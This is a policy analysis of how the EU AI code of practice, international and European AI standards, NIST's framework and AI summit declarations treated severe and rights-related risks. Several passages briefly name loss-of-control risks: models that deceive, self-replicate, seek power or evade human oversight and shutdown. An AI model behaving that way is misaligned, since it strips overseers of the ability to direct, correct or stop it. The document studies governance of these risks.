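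Automated AI research did lose its own entry. The chairs originally worried that models doing AI research could greatly speed up the field and lead to unpredictable new models, even while people remained in charge of every model. In the final text, the ability to automate research appears only in a list of possible sources of risk, and the entry on loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models. A developer whose models doubled the pace of its research under close supervision might therefore have no risk that it must assess under loss of control. It would still have to tell the AI Office how it uses its models to develop others and how it plans to improve them over the next six months.

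The entry on loss of control became more precise. The November version referred to an inability to control powerful autonomous models. The December version had a milder name but gave examples, such as models that evade oversight. The chairs restored the original name in the third draft. In the final text, they defined the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and listed deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. A similar concern had ended up in a footnote in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines.

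### The dispute over "systemic risk"

The chairs gave a legal reason for moving discrimination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

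On the chairs' reading, a risk qualifies only if it comes from what the most advanced models can do. A fairly weak model can sort job applications in a racist way, but helping a novice through the hard steps of making a biological weapon may take abilities that only the best models have.

The chairs' other reason was that rights risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, quoted this passage and disputed both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that these duties apply only to models that have already met the Act's test of advanced capability, so the chairs were adding a second test for each risk. It pointed out that the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, name harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy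 as risks of these models. It also argued that advanced models multiply old harms because so many other products depend on them.

CDT then examined the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act does not require companies to assess risks to rights. The AI Act's own rules on rights mostly apply to finished systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's biased model has to manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design, but it may be unable to remove the model's bias. Possibly nobody has a duty to look for that bias if the model's developer doesn't.

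This practical argument is more convincing than CDT's reading of the definition. Under the Act, a risk can have a significant impact by harming fundamental rights, but it must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT replied that some risks to rights meet this condition too, citing research in which larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English. This evidence is useful, but a bias that grows with model size is not necessarily specific to the most advanced models.

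The chairs' reading doesn't fully explain their decision either. They had listed the same condition in the second draft but still required developers to assess discrimination. They attributed discrimination there to models' "propensities", or tendencies, which fit awkwardly with a definition about capabilities. By March they were applying the condition more strictly, although the Act had not changed.

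A narrow reading also suited the chairs' plan for the code as a whole. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the final text, the nine people responsible for the chapter said they had written it for only 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the group small by raising the threshold or taking other steps, such as announcing that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

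Civil society groups worried that the decision would carry over into later standards. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), they argued that the third draft was unfit as a model for those standards because it included fundamental rights for information only.

### What happened to the duties

The chairs changed the duties more than the list of risks, and they recorded many of the developers' objections.

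The commitment to independent testing weakened and then recovered. The first draft committed developers to enough independent expert testing before they deployed a model. Developers objected that there were few qualified testers yet, and feared that testing would become a system of official approval. Other participants wanted mandatory tests. In December the chairs limited outside testing before release to cases where developers could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or lacked the expertise to assess it themselves.

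The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored a general duty of outside assessment, with an exception for sufficiently safe models. CDT welcomed the change but noted that assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified. In the final text, outside evaluators must test a model unless it is at least as safe as an accepted reference model or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 working days is one example of a proper search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

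The final text contains no performance indicators. The chairs had announced them in the first draft and included many examples in the second. One measured the share of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100 percent. Under another, outside testers would have received access to a released model within 30 days of asking. In March the chairs removed all the indicators, told participants not to expect them in the final text and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final text does set firm deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

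The public transparency commitments were weakened the most. The first draft, in November, committed developers to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports, with some redactions. The second draft still required publication, but the chairs accepted a shorter document in place of the model report because developers had called the duty too burdensome and said it went beyond the Act. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CDT complained made secrecy the default. The final text requires developers to publish only summaries, and only to the extent necessary for that same purpose.

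The duty to protect whistleblowers changed form twice. The chairs first asked for reporting channels and protection under existing EU law. The second draft added details, such as acknowledging a report within seven days. In the third draft, developers directly promised not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a healthy "risk culture". EU whistleblower law still applies, but a developer could argue that it had met the commitment in other ways. The chairs listed whistleblower protection among the remaining legal gaps and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office.

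The AI Office also lost some early information about companies' decisions. The first draft required developers to send it their safety reports before deciding on a release, and to send the same reports they used internally. Developers objected that an early deadline suggested they needed permission. Some participants also warned that company lawyers might insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. The chairs moved the deadline to the day of release and dropped the rule about identical reports. The final text also allows a developer acting in good faith to delay the report by up to 15 working days if it sends an interim report.

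Duties unrelated to catastrophe also became weaker. The first draft required search engine companies to ensure that websites which blocked their AI crawlers did not become harder to find in search results. The copyright section of the European Commission's third draft only encouraged companies to do this. A publisher's search ranking matters much less than loss of control, so the severity of the risk cannot explain why these duties became weaker.

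### Who signed, and how the rules are enforced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

The Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

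The chairs doubted that the AI Office was ready. In July 2025 they recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay for technical experts, and a foresight unit, because no one was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

### Why the extreme risks stayed

The code is strong evidence against the claim that the gravest risks are always dropped first. Loss of control is among the most disputed of these risks, and its definition became clearer over the code's four versions. The code is an imperfect exception, though, because it made rights risks optional, and mass violations of rights are also among the gravest risks. Large-scale discrimination or surveillance could amount to such a violation.

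The AI Act helps explain why the code kept the extreme risks, but it doesn't fully explain why discrimination was treated differently. Legislators had already decided that developers must deal with systemic risks, so no company could block the subject by refusing to sign. The Act's recitals mention loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, which gave the chairs authority to require developers to address them. But the recitals also mention discrimination, and the definition of systemic risk did not change between December, when discrimination was on the required list, and March, when it was not.

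Unsettled science doesn't explain it either. NIST considers methods of testing for bias ready for standards, whereas tests for loss of control are much newer. If the chairs had set aside whatever was least settled, they would have kept discrimination and dropped loss of control. Their argument about other laws is closer to the defense that omitted items are better handled elsewhere, and its strength depends on how good those laws are.

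Developers' influence is easiest to see in the duties. The chairs linked developers' objections to changes in the duties on publication, outside testing and the timing of reports, and those changes affected every risk on the list. There is no comparable record of developers asking the chairs to move discrimination, though they may well have welcomed the move, since bias affects products they already sell.

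Another possibility is that the extreme risks stayed because the duties attached to them were light. Under the final text, a developer promises to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is a serious promise, but the developer also defines what is acceptable. In the second draft, the chairs wanted, where possible, risk levels on a fixed scale that would allow comparison between companies. They dropped that aim from the final text and left each company to define and justify its own levels. The chapter was probably easier to sign because no company had to accept a limit set by someone else. xAI's choice to accept the safety chapter and reject the copyright rules also fits this explanation.

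Low cost cannot explain why some risks were chosen over others, though. A developer could have set its own limits for discrimination just as easily, and testing for discrimination would probably have cost less than testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

The remaining explanation is the chairs' own judgment. In the drafting principles of the first three versions, they wrote that commitments should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". In the second draft, they also explained that they had chosen the required risks partly by asking how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Doubt about loss of control gives skeptics a reason to refuse in a negotiation between governments, but here they had no veto, and the chairs' principles treated that doubt as a reason for stricter duties.

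The AI Office chose the chairs, and chairs with other priorities might have made a different list. The Office also gave the chairs it chose legal advice, and it noted in the second draft that its own guidelines might be the place to define systemic risk. The stricter reading that made discrimination optional may therefore have come from the Commission's lawyers.

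## Technical standards: procedures agreed, limits on risk left open

The EU's code of practice lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI standards that companies and national delegations write by consensus mostly do the same. They contain detailed instructions for finding, recording and treating risks, but very few limits on risk. ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies also keep their working drafts confidential, which makes it harder to learn who removed what.

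### Where an objection can stop a clause

An ISO/IEC standard on AI normally goes through five stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What an opponent of a clause can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating national bodies, by a two-thirds vote | Vote against the project or ask for a narrower scope |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group, without a formal vote | Argue the clause out before any country votes on it |
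| Committee draft | The committee's leadership, which looks for consensus and can accept a two-thirds majority in doubtful cases | Send in a comment that the committee must answer |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, by two-thirds of participating members and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Vote no and offer to switch if the clause changes |
| Final draft, if the text has changed on a technical point | The same bodies, with the same thresholds | Vote no on the whole text, since it is too late to amend the clause |

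The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that in February 2026 national bodies were voting on whether to start a standard on teams of people and machines, while guidance on human oversight of AI had already reached the enquiry ballot.

A lone opponent has the most power early on, in the working group, where a few determined experts can gradually weaken a clause without a vote. From the enquiry ballot onward, an opponent has to threaten to reject a whole standard that it may otherwise want, and needs enough allies to carry out the threat. Underdal's law should therefore apply less strictly here than under formal consensus. But supporters of a strict clause face the same difficulty if the working group leaves it out. They have to persuade the committee to add it or find enough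 countries willing to reject the standard without it.

### Certifying the developer of a dangerous model

Two of the subcommittee's best-known standards date from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to govern its AI. Outside auditors can certify an organization against it. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidance to AI. It contains only recommendations, so organizations can't be certified against it.

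A developer could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if it found in its own tests that its new model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen.

1. The developer decides which parts of its business the management system covers, and includes the team that built the model.
2. Its managers adopt an AI policy and set criteria for acceptable risk. They choose to accept any risk of mass death that they put below 1 percent a year.
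3. Staff assess the model and estimate the risk at 0.8 percent. They add a filter against obvious requests and lower the estimate to 0.5 percent.
4. They document the possible effects on individuals and society, compare their safeguards with the standard's annex of 38 controls, and justify any control they leave out.
5. A manager signs for the remaining risk, and the company audits its own system and reviews the results.

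The outside auditor would object if staff had skipped the assessment or released a model that broke the company's own limit, and might object if the limit contradicted the law or company policy. But the standard sets no maximum risk against which to judge the managers' 1 percent limit. If the pathogen would kill a million people, a 0.5 percent annual risk means an expected 5,000 deaths a year, and the company's documentation would still meet the standard.

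An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a developer's management system, not its model, but a customer who sees it on the developer's website could easily take it to mean that the model is safe. A single limit on risk would make little sense in the standard, which has to suit both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains the most advanced models. Records kept under the standard could also help a regulator or a court, because they show that a named manager accepted a stated risk.

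Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 treats dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, or loss of control as a separate subject. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to addressing loss of control in its guidance on human reviewers who can override an AI system's decisions. ISO/IEC 23894 treats the level of automation as a source of risk. Following ISO's general guidance, it lists stopping the activity as one way to treat a risk, but it sets no condition under which a developer must stop.

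In 2024 the subcommittee published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers observing a system's state and transferring control to a person or another system. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require anyone to use the specification.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limit on risk and does not require organizations to state in advance what would halt a release. Without the working drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether any delegation asked for a limit and was refused, so these gaps may not be omissions. The argument that standards record only settled practice could explain the missing limit, since no threshold was generally accepted in 2023. It less easily explains why organizations need not state their own conditions for halting a release.

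### A European committee with a law to serve

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. The European Commission has asked it for harmonised standards under the AI Act. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a legal presumption of compliance.

The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or border control. It does not cover the separate duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the code of practice addresses for now. The committee therefore never had to argue over a threshold for those models.

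Experts in a JTC 21 working group write the draft, and an editor proposes an answer to each comment. Anyone dissatisfied can ask the group to reconsider. The Commission reviews the draft, which then goes to a public enquiry. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, while 17 partner and liaison organizations can only comment. To pass, a draft needs enough support both by number of national members and by votes weighted by population. Normally a formal vote follows, and then the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally after that.

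The European Commission's power to refuse a standard can make the text stronger as well as weaker. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Although ISO and IEC had accepted the standard by consensus, the Commission, which was outside the committee, ruled it unsuitable, citing fundamental differences over the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the system.

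JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 itself, and national bodies rejected the first version. ETUC reported that the enquiry, which ended in January 2026, failed on both counts and drew 1,288 comments. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London to address requests for reconsideration. The revised text went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and became the first standard approved under the Act. National bodies were evidently willing to delay a text that was already late and much wanted. Because the drafts are confidential, it is unclear whether they wanted it stricter or looser.

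### The dispute over fundamental rights

The Commission's complaint about "risk" is central to the argument over rights. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, so a discriminatory hiring tool counts as a risk partly because it may bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The AI Act is concerned with the risk to the applicant whom the tool rejects.

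In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). In May 2026 it sent a draft to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which largely adopts the Act's view of risk. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope clause excludes the management of risks faced by organizations.

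Supporters of duties to protect rights won less on how to apply them. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its guidance on setting those criteria for interferences with rights is only in an informative annex. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows that JTC 21's document on assessing effects on fundamental rights will be only a technical report. The committee's draft on bias covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. Other laws deal with deliberate discrimination, but an auditor using only this standard would have no reason to look for it.

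Engineers can choose an acceptable failure rate for a brake, but the tolerable rate of wrongful asylum refusals is a political question. The draft leaves that question to the provider, who has the most to gain from setting the rate high, instead of returning it to legislators.

The risk management draft comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to a stopping condition. An AI system conforms only if its overall remaining risk is acceptable, both for its intended purpose and for misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider that applied its criteria honestly might therefore have to keep a product off the market. For human oversight, the draft relies on a separate JTC 21 standard, which is also unfinished.

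### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The European Commission answered that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded and warns that they may not be representative. A bare majority of respondents would be 74 people, or 38 percent of those eligible. If most of the 49 who did not respond work for companies, business could still have the majority. The "independents" may also include self-employed consultants with AI companies as clients, which is why Corporate Europe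 Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

Outsiders cannot check the committee's membership in detail, because its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about who else attended. Even the total number of experts depends on who is counted. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) mentions more than 300 experts from 24 countries at one plenary, and over 1,000 more in the national committees that follow the work.

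Numbers are also an imperfect measure of influence. EU law recognizes four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They are non-voting observers on the committee but can join its working groups with the same rights as other experts, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). They can also attach opinions to a draft for every voter to see. The small-business organization leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards, and the workers' organization, ETUC, leads the one on inclusiveness.

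On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission had rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to let the companies take part, but it does not justify keeping the public from knowing which ones do.

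### Missed deadlines and a later law

JTC 21 fell well behind schedule. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), the risk management draft reached public enquiry in May 2026, nearly 15 months after its February 2025 due date. The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Act's rules for high-risk systems were supposed to start in August 2026.

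In slides published by the Council of the EU, the standards bodies blamed the delay on the technical complexity of the work, the time needed to build consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Commercial stakes may also have contributed, since Simcoe found that they slow committees down, but there is no comparable measurement for JTC 21.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an accelerated procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, the boards would publish it without a formal vote. The committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

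Skipping the formal vote takes away much of an objector's leverage. Normally a country can use its comments to bargain before that vote. Under the accelerated procedure, a country that loses the enquiry vote has to accept the clause until the standard is revised. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and said they preserved consensus. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved opposed them, and CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) notes that some committee members worried the measures would weaken consensus. EN 18286 could not skip its formal vote because it had failed its enquiry.

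The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026. By then only EN 18286 had been approved. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to cite that standard later in the year. The risk management standard has a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, and in July 2026 the standards on bias, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts.

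EU legislators delayed the high-risk rules instead. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of these rules to the availability of standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. The European Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026, which postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties, including risk management and human oversight, did not change.

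Delay in a voluntary process thus helped suspend binding duties that legislators had already agreed on, though no one has shown that any participant intended this. The Commission could have written "common specifications", its own substitute for missing standards, but told the Ombudsman it had no plans to. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had only given itself more time. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from six years to four and clarifying when it may use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Commission could credibly use its own specifications, anyone hoping to gain from stalling would have less leverage.

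### Little room for frontier safety

The rush also delayed new subjects. According to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter, the technical boards decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone registering any JTC 21 proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards had completed their enquiry. A member who wanted a European standard on dangerous capabilities would have had to wait, regardless of the proposal's merits or how many countries supported it.

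The international subcommittee has more freedom. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. The major projects included guidance on the risks of generative AI, a series on testing and a common format for reporting incidents. Earlier that year it had approved a project on evaluating large language models, which is to cover bias, security and risk management. None of these titles mentions loss of control or dangerous capabilities, but titles are weak evidence, and the testing series could well cover both. In 2024 Fort suggested standards for independent outside scrutiny, deployment of frontier models and monitoring of new information about what models can do. The 2026 projects only partly overlap with these suggestions.

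Galisai (2026) argues that general standards should define procedures and the evidence a company must keep, while separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. This works well for medical devices, where doctors and regulators know what counts as a failure. A general-purpose model has no sector, so it is unclear who would write its profile, and its thresholds could easily be missing from both the general standard and the profiles.

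### Why engineers agree where governments do not

Nora von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that technical experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily worked together on technical AI standards. Governments were much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards. She attributes the difference to the organization's membership, the issue it deals with, and the "game" the participants are playing.

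The last term comes from game theory. Two companies that want their systems to exchange data both lose if there is no common format, so each would rather accept the other's format than have none. But when two governments disagree about surveillance, either may prefer no rule to the other's rule.

She describes her evidence as preliminary, and the three variables are hard to separate. The technical standards came from experts in standards bodies and the ethical ones from governments in international organizations, so the people, the issue and the game all changed together. JTC 21 is a rough test, because its technical experts have to write standards on an ethical issue. Their work has been long delayed and has produced a draft that doesn't set acceptable risk levels, which suggests that the issue causes trouble even when engineers write the standards. But their standards will also have legal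 effects that most standards don't, so the game is different too. On this reasoning, a threshold for dangerous models would be hard to agree on anywhere, because companies don't need a common one to do business with each other the way they need a common data format.

### Deletion by order at NIST

The US standards institute NIST consulted widely on its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, and called the process consensus-driven, but it gave nobody a vote on the clauses. The framework is voluntary and, much like ISO/IEC 42001, lets each organization set its own risk tolerance. But it also advises that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, and calls for ways to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. NIST, which controlled its own text, went further on stopping than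 the ISO/IEC committee did in the same year, though only as advice.

But because NIST controls the framework's text, content can also be removed easily, without a committee's agreement or any obligation to answer objections. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which directed NIST to revise the framework and eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This affected more than incidental wording, because one of the framework's governance categories deals with workforce diversity.

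The plan did not ask NIST to remove the advice on catastrophic risks, and elsewhere it called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. As in the EU's code of practice, the most extreme dangers kept their place while subjects closer to discrimination lost theirs, and no reluctant party had a veto in either case. The administration seems simply to have disagreed with the references it wanted removed. They placed few burdens on the White House, so the view that powerful participants remove what would bind them doesn't explain the change well either. A later president could restore the references just as quickly.

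## Summit declarations from Bletchley to Paris 2026

Governments have issued five main joint texts on AI since 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi, and Paris again in November 2026. None is legally binding, and no government could block one by refusing to sign.

| Text | Governments that signed | Notable absences | Words closest to severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
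| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended | Thresholds at which risk "would be severe" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and the EU on one official list | None of the leading AI powers | "potential security aspects" |
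| Paris, November 2026 | Six countries, or nine on the Dutch government's list | United States, China | "loss of control" |

### From a warning to a deadline

The governments at Bletchley agreed that AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", the Institute of Export & International Trade reported. The British hosts had sought such wording before the summit. The signatories, including China and the United States, also warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that don't do what people want.

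*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* asks much less of AI developers than its warning of grave risk might suggest. In it, governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be as transparent as suited the context about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could ignore this encouragement without breaking any promise. The declaration therefore fits the prediction that even skeptics will accept a sentence that names a grave risk but requires no action.

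Six months later in Seoul, governments went further, in two groups of different sizes. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). They wanted more countries to set up AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and the institutes to work together through an international network.

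The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* cites the example of models that could help people build biological and chemical weapons, and MLex (2024) adds models that develop ways to evade human oversight. China took part in the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements.

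A threshold is much more demanding than a warning, because it could define the point at which a developer should stop. The ministers did not set one, but they hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, which France was due to host in February 2025.

### What France had cut by 30 January

The statement from the Paris summit contains no thresholds or proposals for them, and no new date. Its drafters also weakened the language on earlier summits. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compares the final statement with an early draft seen by the news service MLex. In the draft, governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary pledges from Bletchley and Seoul, but in the final version they only "note" those pledges. The drafters also removed a reference to the work of the network of safety institutes.

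These changes were already in the draft that Transformer published, dated 30 January 2025, which uses "note" and does not mention the network. The final statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published matches that draft almost word for word, apart from small edits such as filling in the number of countries, so the leak and the criticism that followed seem to have changed nothing.

The drafters cut other subjects too. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the latest drafts had again scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. The 30 January draft barely differs from the final statement, so the drafters had probably made most of these cuts by the end of January too.

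The final Paris 2025 statement still welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and calls for a network of observatories on jobs. It also lists human rights, gender equality and consumer protection among the matters for global reflection. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward". But the statement dropped the thresholds, the monitoring promise and the network that dealt with severe risks. The only specific danger that the signatories promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the reliability of information. Of the five texts, Paris 2025 is the best evidence that drafters cut the gravest risks most heavily, although a count of the clauses in the earliest draft would be a better test.

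Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, called the move away from talk of existential threats a "welcome shift" towards more common concerns. But Claire Fernandez, who leads the digital rights organization EDRi, told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" the harms of AI to people and the environment. The drafters added little about present risks, even if they dropped extreme ones to make room for them.

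### Was it the host or Washington?

The French hosts planned a different kind of summit from the start. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the summit's name changed from "safety" to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. Ministers in Seoul were already calling the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The new theme suited France's summit chief, Anne Bouverot, who did not take catastrophic risks seriously. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organizations had to present their work on emerging security threats in hotels around the city.

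Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in The Times that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If the report is accurate, only the first of these demands was met. The final statement refers to the UN several times and promises to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". France kept the subjects it cared about but left out existential risk, which its own summit chief considered fanciful.

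The timing doesn't rule out American influence. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and the leaked draft is dated ten days later, while the early draft seen by MLex may have been written before or after he took office. But the French didn't need American pressure to lose interest in thresholds, and the Americans refused to sign the declaration anyway.

Neither the United States nor Britain immediately explained why it had not signed, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The declaration imposed no regulations, so his remarks explain the administration's general attitude better than its refusal to sign. Many people suspected that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity.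 Transformer had predicted this before the summit, and Herbie Bradley, one of its sources, had suggested that Britain should consider refusing if the Americans did.

Britain gave a nearly opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesperson quoted by The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain agreed with much of the rest of the declaration. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that when journalists asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". The spokesperson added that Britain had backed a separate summit statement on cybersecurity.

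There is reason to doubt Britain's explanation that it didn't sign the Paris statement because the text had too little on global governance and national security. A year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which has no more on global governance and nothing on national security. The difference was that the United States, which had not signed the Paris statement, signed this one, though British ministers may simply have become less demanding.

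### Institutes without "safety" in their names

Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the British body as focusing on risks with security implications, and the American one as favoring innovation while prioritizing national security.

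The new names suggest a retreat from severe risks, but the work doesn't entirely bear this out. Singh and colleagues report that these institutes now test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Earlier concerns had included bias and freedom of speech. An institute that stops working on bias but still tests for biological threats has kept the gravest part of its job. Loss of control has a less certain place under the new names, since a model that evades its operators could be dangerous even if no enemy or criminal is involved.

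Singh and colleagues also counted references to "AI safety" in the first four summit declarations and found 15 in the Bletchley text, 14 in the leaders' declaration from Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris statement reaches 6 only if the count includes the adjective "safe", a mention of "Trust and Safety" and the official name of the Bletchley summit. Counting words is crude, but here it gives roughly the same picture as reading the texts.

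### New Delhi: a text that everyone could sign

India invited far more participants and had a different purpose. It wanted to discuss how poorer countries could get access to AI and use it in farming, health care and schools. Singh and colleagues present this change of focus as a correction to a conversation that the developers of frontier models and a few rich countries had dominated. The signatories recognized the value of cheaper AI, shared research facilities and training for workers.

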